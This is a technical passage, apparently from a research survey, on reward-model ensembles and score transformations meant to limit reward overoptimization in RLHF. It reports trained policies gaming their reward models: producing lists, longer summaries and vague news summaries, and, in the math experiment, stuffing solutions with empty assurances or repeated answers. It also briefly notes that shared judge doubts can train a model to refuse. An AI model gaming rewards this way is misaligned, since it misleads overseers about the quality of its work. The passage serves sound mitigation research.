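The adversary's best weights are proportional to $e^{-r_j/\beta}$. The calculation is the same as for the best policy under a KL penalty, except that the tilt is towards low rewards instead of high ones. In finance, the formula is called the entropic risk measure.

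If $\beta$ is very large, any departure from equal weights is too expensive, and the score is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest member, and the score is the minimum. In between, one can expand the formula in terms of the distribution of possible rewards for the response:

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

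Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that distribution, and $\kappa_3$ measures its asymmetry. For a Gaussian, every term after the variance term is zero, which leaves the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

Hahami and colleagues propose this value of $\lambda$ as a default, with $\beta$ equal to the KL coefficient in training, so that developers have one fewer setting to tune. However, they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. The default can also be extreme. Coste and colleagues trained with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives $\lambda=50$, but $\lambda=0.5$ worked best for them in best-of-$n$, which has no KL coefficient.

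Pessimism is a choice. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version, which averages over the uncertainty without an adversary, and the uncertainty term changes sign. For a Gaussian, the score becomes $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty raises it. The pessimistic version is preferable because optimization selects for overestimates.

### When the variance penalty goes too far

The exact formula always gives a score between the minimum and the mean, but the variance penalty can fall below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of ten in which eight members rate a suspect response highly and two flag it. Suppose the eight give it 2 and the two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.6, so with $\lambda=2$ the penalized score is

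$$1.4-2\times1.6=-1.8$$

No member scored the response below −1, and the exact formula with the matching $\beta=0.25$ gives −0.6. Under the variance penalty, this response would lose to one that all ten members score at −1, although no member scores that other response higher and eight score it much lower.

The outlier test shows the same thing. When one member scores a response 10 and the other four score it 0, the variance penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ returns −8, while the exact formula with $\beta=1$ returns 0.22. The exact result never exceeds $\beta\log\frac{J}{J-1}$, however high the fifth score goes, so the formula limits how much an outlier can raise the combined reward without penalizing the response.

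Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty over the exact formula for small ensembles. The exact formula depends strongly on the lowest possible scores, which a small ensemble may not contain, so it is too optimistic on average. For example, if one in ten of the reward models a developer could have trained would flag a response, an ensemble of five includes none of them 59% of the time.

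The variance isn't easy to estimate from five members either. For Gaussian scores with $J$ members, the relative error of the estimate is $\sqrt{2/(J-1)}$, or 71% for five members and 47% for ten. The asymmetry and the later terms are even harder to estimate. A small $\lambda$ limits the effect of these errors. In the ten-member example, the penalized score stays above the lowest member's score as long as $\lambda$ is below 1.5.

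If the distribution of possible rewards has a heavy lower tail, the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is infinite, and the entropic score is minus infinity for every $\beta$. An actual ensemble still returns a finite score, but that score depends mostly on its lowest member's reward. Heavy upper tails don't cause this problem because the formula limits the influence of high outliers.

For heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest a quantile-based measure such as conditional value at risk, which is the average of a chosen fraction of the scores, taken from the lowest up. In the ten-member example, the lowest fifth averages −1, the lowest half averages 0.8, and the whole ensemble averages 1.4. This measure also moves from the minimum to the mean as the fraction grows, and it is finite as long as the mean is.

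### Averaging weights instead of scores

All the rules so far require every member to score every response, so memory use and computation grow with the ensemble. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the members' parameters, which leaves a single reward model to run.

Weight averaging combines several reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, into one by averaging each parameter across them. The models differ in data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and sometimes start from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage. Averaging fails for networks trained separately from scratch, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough that the averaged model's accuracy is at least the average of theirs.

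If the members' parameters are close together, averaging parameters gives nearly the same scores as averaging outputs. Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer model to explain the remaining difference. Suppose each training run learns to use a feature of the text with probability $p$. With many members, the feature's influence on the score is proportional to $p$ when outputs are averaged, and to $p^2$ when parameters are averaged, because averaging scales the feature by $p$ in each layer. Parameter averaging therefore scales a feature that 90% of the runs learn by 0.81 and one that 20% learn by 0.04, which raises the ratio of their influence from 4.5 to about 20.

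Weight averaging should therefore suppress quirks that only a few runs learn, including memorized labelling mistakes. To test this, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the average of the members' scores did, and it was more accurate on responses from new sources.

By the same argument, a bias that every run learns has $p=1$ and keeps its full influence, while correct features that only some runs learn lose some of theirs. If all the members prefer long answers, weight averaging could make length matter more relative to other features. Weight averaging also leaves no separate member scores, so the developer cannot use the minimum or penalize disagreement.

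Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merge parts of one model instead of whole models. They copy each feed-forward layer into eight "experts", one of which is always active, and train the model on preference data. They then merge the experts back into a single layer, with a fixed weight for the always-active expert and learned weights for the rest. They note that ordinary ensembles and weight averaging remain vulnerable when members have similar biases. The same risk applies to their own experts, which start as identical copies and learn from the same data.

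### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

To keep a measure of disagreement, a developer can make the ensemble members smaller. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts the storage for ten separately parameterized reward models at about 90 gigabytes, with a base model of only 2 billion parameters. Attaching ten output layers to one shared base instead gives ten scores in a single pass.

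Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, go a step further and let each member make small changes throughout the network. The technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices. Member $j$ uses

$$W_j=W+B_jA_j$$

An adapter often has less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. Ensemble members that differ only in these few parameters tend to give similar scores, and when they do, their disagreement is a poor guide to their errors.

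Zhai and colleagues therefore encourage diversity among ensemble members during training. They stack the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_J$ and increase the nuclear norm of the stack (the sum of its singular values) relative to its overall size. If all members have the same $A_j$, the stack has no more independent directions than one member. If five equally large members have directions that don't overlap, the relative nuclear norm can be $\sqrt5$ times as high as if they were identical. The training reward is then the mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Members with different parameters can still make the same mistakes, because they can use different directions to learn the same bias from the same data.

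A Bayesian last layer gets an uncertainty estimate from a single model. The model turns a response into a list of features $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top z$. Instead of one best value for the weights $\theta$, the method estimates a Gaussian distribution of plausible values. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of the reward is

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\alpha I+\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

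where $I$ is the identity matrix, $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in training comparison $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how tightly the weights are held near zero beforehand. Take $\alpha=1$ and suppose one feature differed by one unit in 99 comparisons, while another never differed. One unit of the familiar feature then adds an uncertainty of 0.1, and one unit of the unfamiliar feature adds 1.

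This uncertainty estimate is high for responses unlike the training data, which is useful because optimization tends to move towards such responses. But it reflects only the amount of data, so it can't reveal errors in them. If the people who compared responses consistently favoured long ones, the model will reward length with very low uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues find the method attractive because its reward distribution is Gaussian by construction, which makes the variance penalty exactly equal to the entropic formula.

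Quantile models predict a distribution of rewards for each response. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of people's ratings and then averages $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over them, where $\lambda$ now sets the emphasis on low ratings. This ranks responses the same way as the entropic formula with $\beta=1/\lambda$. However, the spread of the quantiles reflects disagreement among people, which more data won't remove, whereas the spread of an ensemble is meant to reflect what the reward models haven't learned. Penalizing the quantile spread steers training away from responses that some people strongly dislike, but a response that the model wrongly predicts everyone will like gets no penalty.

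No uncertainty estimate is clearly the best so far. *RewardUQ* compared ensembles of small output networks, LoRA ensembles, a dropout method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and Bayesian last layers, and found that their ranking changed with the dataset and the base model. Methods that keep the base model fixed, such as the Bayesian last layer, did much better when that base was already a trained reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that existing estimates, including full ensembles, performed inconsistently across three preference datasets. The *RewardUQ* comparison used a standard benchmark and involved no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which estimate would still flag errors after a policy has learned to exploit them.

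## What have experiments with reward model ensembles found?

In most experiments, a policy optimized against an ensemble of reward models gives better responses than one optimized against a single member, and the quality of its responses starts to fall later or not at all. But with long enough training, the policy can still learn to produce responses that most or all members score too highly. The best aggregation rule differs between studies, and it usually beats the others by a small margin.

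### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models shows where they are wrong. They made copies of a language model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random output layer, and trained it on a random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. They then used the ensemble for active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples for people to label. From every 16 candidate comparisons, they picked the one with the most disagreement. A reward model trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen this way was no more accurate than one trained on 4,096 random comparisons.

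Active learning can fail even when disagreement is a good guide to error, for example if all the comparisons are about equally informative. To compare disagreement with error directly, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from it. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and even the higher correlation explains only about 13% of the variation in error.

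The researchers suspected that the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model. Their experiments covered only summaries, and they didn't optimize a policy against the ensemble. This left open whether an ensemble could prevent overoptimization.

### A larger reward model in place of people

Coste and colleagues studied that question in 2023 using the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger "gold" reward model supplies the labels in place of people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

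Human annotators often disagree, so Coste and colleagues also made a noisy version of the data by reversing 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, which differed only in their random seeds.

The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With proxies of 44 million parameters, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score above the average for single models. The increase was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

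Percentage increases in reward are hard to interpret because the reward's zero point is arbitrary, so win rates are clearer. In the noisy best-of-$n$ test, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's choice about 58% of the time under each of the three rules. A 75% increase in score therefore corresponded to a fairly modest advantage on individual prompts.

The rules differed more under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. With noisy labels and the smallest proxies (7 million parameters), policies trained on the mean beat those trained on single models only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty.

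In PPO, neither of these two rules prevented overoptimization without a KL penalty, but both did with a small KL coefficient of 0.01, and quality did not noticeably drop. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The combination may work because the ensemble rules discourage responses on which members disagree, while the KL penalty discourages unfamiliar responses that all members may misjudge in the same way.

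Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew to about two and a half times its initial value when the policy trained on their mean reward, but rose only about 20% under a variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses that some members rated much higher than others did. The gold scores also improved under the penalty, which matters because the policy is rewarded for reducing disagreement, so low disagreement alone wouldn't show that the penalty worked.

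Going from three ensemble members to four made a noticeable difference, and a fifth added little, as one would expect if the members' errors are correlated. Choosing one good reward model instead of an ensemble would have been difficult. In one best-of-$n$ comparison, only the model with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize.

The experiment tests how well ensembles handle mistakes in learning from labels, but it can't test how they handle a bias in the labels themselves. The gold model's scores define true quality, so if it scores long answers higher, a proxy that rewards length is correct by definition. The reversed labels were chosen at random, so they didn't favour any particular kind of response.

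The sample answers show how much a gold score can miss. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single model repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma "a major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a more varied answer, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each size.

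The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels on whether one text follows from another. Eisenstein and colleagues could build an ensemble from each set of 25 reward models by choosing five that shared one pretraining run or five from different runs.

The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. The largest ones agreed with people on 71.4% of the Reddit comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Differences appeared when each model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries. On average, the model that picked a summary scored it 2.21 points above a random one. Other models from the same pretraining run scored it 1.96 points above, and models from other runs scored it 1.68 points above. About a quarter of the apparent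 gain therefore disappeared under a model with different pretraining, compared with only 11% under one with the same pretraining, because models from one pretraining run share errors that models from another run can reveal.

A larger T5 reward model compared the selected summaries with summaries from the starting policy. Averaging five models with different pretraining gave a win rate of 90.0%, averaging five with the same pretraining gave 87.3%, and single models gave 85.3% on average. The next table compares the rules for ensembles with different pretraining, using best-of-64 for summaries and best-of-32 for dialogue.

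| Rule | Summaries, 220M reward models | Summaries, 3B reward models | Dialogue, 3B reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Standard-deviation penalty | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Every ensemble rule beat the single models. Taking the minimum score came last among the ensemble rules in both columns for the largest models, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged it inferior overall. For summaries with the smallest models, however, it slightly outperformed the mean. They suggest that the small models' scores vary more, which makes a cautious rule more useful.

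Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient. The table shows the larger T5 model's scores for dialogue when the smallest reward models supplied the reward.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Mean of five, same pretraining | Mean of five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
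| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, using an ensemble made little difference. As the penalty weakened, quality collapsed under single reward models and under the ensemble whose members shared pretraining. It fell much less under the ensemble whose members had different pretraining. Penalizing disagreement among that ensemble's members lowered the score from 1.22 to 0.64. With the two larger sizes of reward model, the ensembles with different pretraining showed no such decline.

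The T5 evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to judge the policies trained with the largest reward models. PaLM 2 also rated the policies trained with ensembles higher. But in some reinforcement learning runs, win rates under PaLM 2 fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, and the T5 evaluator's scores showed only part of this decline.

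### Exploits that survive an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the trained policies wrote. They found several habits that training on an ensemble's mean did not prevent:

- In dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the human comparison data were lists. After training, the figure was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
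- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out most specific details, such as numbers.

The first two habits, using lists and writing longer summaries, look like errors the reward models shared, though they probably arose differently. Lists were equally common among the answers people preferred and those they rejected, so the labels gave no obvious reason to reward them, yet the reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same direction. People did prefer slightly longer summaries, and optimization amplified that preference into a large increase in length.

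In the news summaries, by contrast, a vague summary may actually contradict the article less often than a detailed one. If so, the reward models measured factual consistency correctly, and leaving out details was the easiest way to score well. Adding more reward models to the ensemble would not help, because none of them rewards detail. This may also explain why ensembles brought only small gains on that task.

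Disagreement between ensemble members is a poor warning in such cases. Members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but they can agree confidently about responses far from their training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) draws the same conclusion and argues for keeping the policy close to responses in the reward model's training data.

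### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing variance among its members "practically" eliminates overoptimization in best-of-$n$, and that adding a small KL penalty to these methods prevents it in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it. The results are closer than these conclusions suggest, because both studies found that ensembles beat single models and that overoptimization still occurred when the KL penalty in reinforcement learning was too weak.

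One likely reason for the difference is the source of the labels. Human comparisons can contain systematic tendencies, such as a mild preference for length, that every ensemble member learns and a policy can exaggerate. In the synthetic design, the gold model both produced the labels and evaluated the policy, so any preference the proxies copied from it was part of the true reward and would not register as an error. PaLM 2 and direct counts of lists and numbers could reveal copied preferences because they came from outside the training data.

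Training length may also matter. Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence during a single 3,000-step run. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its current KL divergence, so it can look safer than a fully trained one. But when Coste and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, their ensembles remained stable, so short runs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

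The choice of ensemble can't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues used ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, the kind Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective. No experiment has changed the labels, the evaluator and the training length one at a time, so it isn't known how much each contributed.

### Later comparisons of the rules

The three rules from Coste and colleagues became standard baselines for new methods, including in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025). In a recent comparison, Fu and Xue found the reverse of the original ranking. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter policy with PPO against four-member ensembles, using the same KL coefficient of 0.01, and used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the resulting policies with one trained on their own merged reward model.

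| Ensemble rule | Merged model wins | Tie | Ensemble wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

These figures are for the best version of the merged model. The mean came closest to matching it and the minimum did worst, as in most of the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. Unlike those in the 2023 experiment, Fu and Xue's reward models learned from human comparisons. The evidence is indirect, though, because Fu and Xue did not compare the rules with one another. In their test, scoring with four ensemble members took about four times as long as scoring with one.

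Afrin and Shihab compared the rules directly in their GSM8K test with five reward models. Selecting by the mean gave a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems, and selecting by the minimum or with an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each. The best single model, chosen on separate data, got 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable. With so few correct answers available, the test could have missed a moderate advantage for any rule. The test's strength is that it measured quality with an answer key instead of a learned evaluator.

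### Benchmarks of reward uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can also be tested on a fixed benchmark, which takes less compute because nothing is optimized. *RewardUQ*, the February 2026 comparison, did this for reward models built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on a family of Skywork reward models. Each method gave every response a range of plausible rewards. A prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two responses in a comparison did not overlap.

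The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. If $w$ is the fraction of comparisons the model gets right, and $C_{\text{right}}$ and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ are the fractions that it gets confidently right and confidently wrong, the score is

$$\frac{C_{\text{right}}}{w+0.2\,(1-w)}-\frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{(1-w)+0.2\,w}$$

Caution raises a model's score if it removes enough confident mistakes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 predictions right. If it is confident about all of them, it scores 0.40. If it is confident about only 50 of the correct predictions and 5 of the 20 mistakes, it scores 0.46.

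The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small output networks beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Gains from larger models shrank, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

The benchmark's labels come from outside the reward models, so a confident mistake that all members share lowers an ensemble's score. But Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models looked alike on ordinary test data until selection favoured one of them, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results in training.

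### Evaluators from different developers

If different pretraining seeds help, models from different developers might help more. Rentschler and Roberts tried this with language models as evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the GSM8K math problems without using the answer key. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward.

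When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with the true answers as the reward. But when training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The model had found phrases that earned high rewards from most of the evaluators, even though the evaluators came from different developers.

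Averaging log probabilities is a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give an answer a 99% chance of being correct and one gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. Averaging the probabilities would give 75%. One low score could therefore reduce the reward considerably, but the policy still got around this safeguard.

Accuracy was measured against an answer key, so the collapse can't be an artefact of a biased evaluator. But the experiment tested only one ensemble and one rule, the evaluators were small, and one of them changed along with the policy. The training objective also had no KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had found necessary even when using the ensemble's minimum score. The result shows that using evaluators from different developers is not enough by itself, but some combinations of safeguards might still work.

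*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026), a study of reinforcement learning from language model judges, describes a similar limit. A doubt that the judges share can lead the trained model to refuse, and combining the judges into a jury doesn't remove that doubt. A difference of degree in the judges' scores can become a fixed rule in the policy.

In the mathematics experiment, showing the evaluator a small share of the true answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when Rentschler and Roberts provided the true answers for 10% of the training prompts, and declined slightly when they provided 1%.

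The form of the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Once the evaluator accepts nearly everything, rewards barely differ, because raising the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009. On a prompt where the evaluator can see the true answer, the rewards for a correct solution at 99% and a wrong one at 1% differ by 4.6, about 500 times as much. Standard GRPO would shrink this contrast by dividing by the standard deviation within each group, but Rentschler and Roberts left out that step.

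## Does capping or rescaling each component prevent domination?

The minimum and the uncertainty penalties compare the components' scores with one another. A developer can instead transform each score separately and add up the results. A cap limits how much one component can contribute, and rescaling gives all components a similar spread. Either can stop a component from dominating through an extreme score or a wide scale. But neither can remove an error that all components share or make a hard goal easier to reach.

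### Clipping

Clipping replaces every score above a cap $c$ with $c$. Suppose $K$ components have scores between 0 and $c$ after clipping, and their total is $T$. Any $K-1$ of them supply at most $(K-1)c$, so each component must supply at least

$$T-(K-1)\,c$$

If five components are each capped at 20, a total of 90 requires at least 10 from every component, but any four components can reach 80 without the fifth.

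The guarantee therefore matters only if optimization reaches very high totals. In the earlier example of five Pareto scores clipped at 20, each score reaches the cap once in 8,000 draws, so all five reach it about once in $3\times10^{19}$ draws. With a cap of 2, all five reach it once in 33,000 draws. But a cap that low also treats a 2 and a 20 as equal, even if the response that scored 20 really is better.

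A fixed cap also works better on some prompts than others, because Bradley–Terry reward models have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. The same cap can be higher than any response can score on one prompt and lower than every response's score on another.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues use a smoother limit that they set separately for each prompt. They subtract the reward of a reference response and take the logarithm of the sigmoid:

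$$u_k(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

A response four points below the reference gets −4.02, one equal to it gets −0.69, and one four points above it gets −0.02. The transformed score is therefore almost linear below the reference and nearly flat well above it, and it never exceeds 0.

Suppose one response scores 10, 0 and 0 points above its three references, and another scores 2 points above each. The first has the higher raw sum, 10 against 6, but after the transformation the second has the higher sum, −0.38 against −1.39.

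The transformed sum also has a probabilistic meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r_k-r_k^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that the response beats the reference on property $k$. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements are independent given the response, the product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every property, so the sum behaves like a logical "and". With a KL coefficient of 1, training on this sum favours the balanced response in the earlier example (90% on both properties) over the lopsided one (99% and 45%) by a factor of about 1.8.

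Gains also diminish. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes a response 10 times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. Because the transformed sum can't exceed zero, an optimum exists at every KL coefficient, even if the raw rewards have heavy upper tails. But the sum has no lower limit, so one component that wrongly gives a very low score can still rule out a good response, as it can when components are combined by taking their minimum.

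Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness, using a 220-million-parameter reward model for each. A response counted as a win if a larger T5 model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in PPO and in best-of-$n$ with up to 191 samples. It also did better at low KL divergence, where there was little overoptimization to prevent, so the "and" effect probably explains that part of the gain. At high divergence, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap widened.

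The T5 evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, as in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, so counts of known shortcuts are a useful independent check. In tests with a single reward, policies trained on the transformed score wrote fewer lists and less often told users to consult a professional.

Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, as expected, because a per-prompt offset doesn't affect the KL-penalized optimum. Using the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt made results worse. The references also serve as the weights, since a component with a low reference levels off sooner and leaves more of the optimization pressure to the others.

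### A later comparison

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several transformations of a single reward model's score in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
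|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, reference at the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference score | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse seen with the raw score, but by this measure it left the policy no better than it started. Clipping failed completely, probably because the cap rose with the running mean of the policy's scores, so higher scores still increased the reward. In the same set-up, a fixed cap such as 5 did reduce overoptimization.

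Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's implied probability that a response beats the reference tracked the judge's win rate up to about 80%, but the relationship weakened beyond that.

Part of the sigmoid's advantage may come from PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make this prediction unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52%, while the run with the sigmoid ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward ended with a slightly higher win rate than the sigmoid.

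The comparison used one reward model at a time, so it doesn't test the "and" effect. A sum of plain sigmoids would weaken that effect, because failing a component lowers the total by at most one point. A response with a 100% chance of being good on one property and a 40% chance on the other would score 1.4, beating a response with 65% on each, which would score 1.3, although the second response is slightly more likely to be good on both.

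### Equal spread, unequal tails

Standardizing subtracts a component's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the components are uncorrelated and Gaussian and have equal weights, each then contributes an equal share of the gain. The three components with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3, which contributed 9%, 9% and 82%, would each contribute a third.

Dividing a component by a constant is the same as changing its weight, so it doesn't change the tail's exponent. After standardizing, a Pareto score with tail index 3 still lies more than five standard deviations above its mean about once in 200 draws, compared with once in 3.5 million for a Gaussian score. The Gaussian and exponential components compared earlier had equal variances, yet the exponential one supplied 92% of the gain at a KL coefficient of 1.1. If the tail index is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the sample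 variance depends mostly on the largest score.

### What GRPO's standardization does to outliers and weights

GRPO standardizes the combined score within each group of $n$ responses, which limits the influence of any one response. Suppose $n-1$ responses have the same score and one scores $x$ points higher. The group mean is $x/n$ above the common score, and the standard deviation is $x\sqrt{n-1}/n$. The outlier's advantage is

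$$A=\frac{x-x/n}{x\sqrt{n-1}/n}=\sqrt{n-1}$$

The size of the outlier cancels. In a group of eight it gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it leads by a hundredth of a point or by a million, and the other seven get −0.38. (Implementations that divide by $n-1$ when computing the variance give 2.47.)

Li and colleagues derive the general case, which shows that no response can exceed this value. If a response scores $\delta$ above the mean of the others, and the others have variance $v$, their formula becomes

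$$A=\sqrt{n-1}\;\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2+n\,v}}$$

With $n=8$ and $v=1$, leads of 1, 3 and 10 points give advantages of 0.9, 1.9 and 2.5. Outliers can still do harm under this limit, because each time an extreme error appears, training reinforces it almost as strongly as the limit allows. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues produced with artificially heavy tails happened under GRPO.

The same cancellation can erase a weight. If $m$ responses in a group share a higher score and the rest share a lower one, the advantages are

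$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}\quad\text{and}\quad-\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}}$$

whatever the gap between the two scores. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity 0.1. On a hard problem, none of eight responses is correct and three are brief. The brief ones get an advantage of 1.29, exactly as they would if brevity had a weight of 1. If one of the five long responses had been correct, the brief ones would have got −0.20. A small weight therefore works only when a more heavily weighted component also varies within the group.

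Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, keeps the weight, so the brief responses on the hard problem would get only 0.06. But skipping the division also removes the limit on outliers.

### Standardizing each component first

An outlier in one component can outweigh the other components if GRPO adds up the scores before standardizing. In the next table, component A gives 100 to one of eight responses and 0 to the rest, while component B gives 1 to four responses and 0 to the rest.

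| Responses | A | B | Advantage, sum first | Advantage, each component first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 0 | 2.65 | 1.65 |
| Four | 0 | 1 | −0.36 | 0.62 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −1.38 |

Passing B adds only 0.03 to the advantage when GRPO sums the components before standardizing, compared with 2 when it standardizes each component first. The outlier still gets the highest advantage, so standardizing first preserves B's signal but does not remove A's error.

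Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, use this order. If $r_{ik}$ is component $k$'s score for response $i$, their advantage is

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{ik}-\text{mean}_j(r_{jk})}{\text{std}_j(r_{jk})}$$

The MO-GRPO paper proves that, under its method, each of $K$ uncorrelated components has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage when the group is large. Under ordinary GRPO, the correlation is proportional to the component's standard deviation. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO and 0.71 each under MO-GRPO. Correlated components still get extra influence under MO-GRPO. If two of three components have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the third, their correlations with the advantage are 0.84 each, and the third's is only 0.47. This is one reason to group related criteria before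 adding them.

GDPO makes the same calculation, with optional weights on the standardized components, and then standardizes the total again across the whole batch of prompts:

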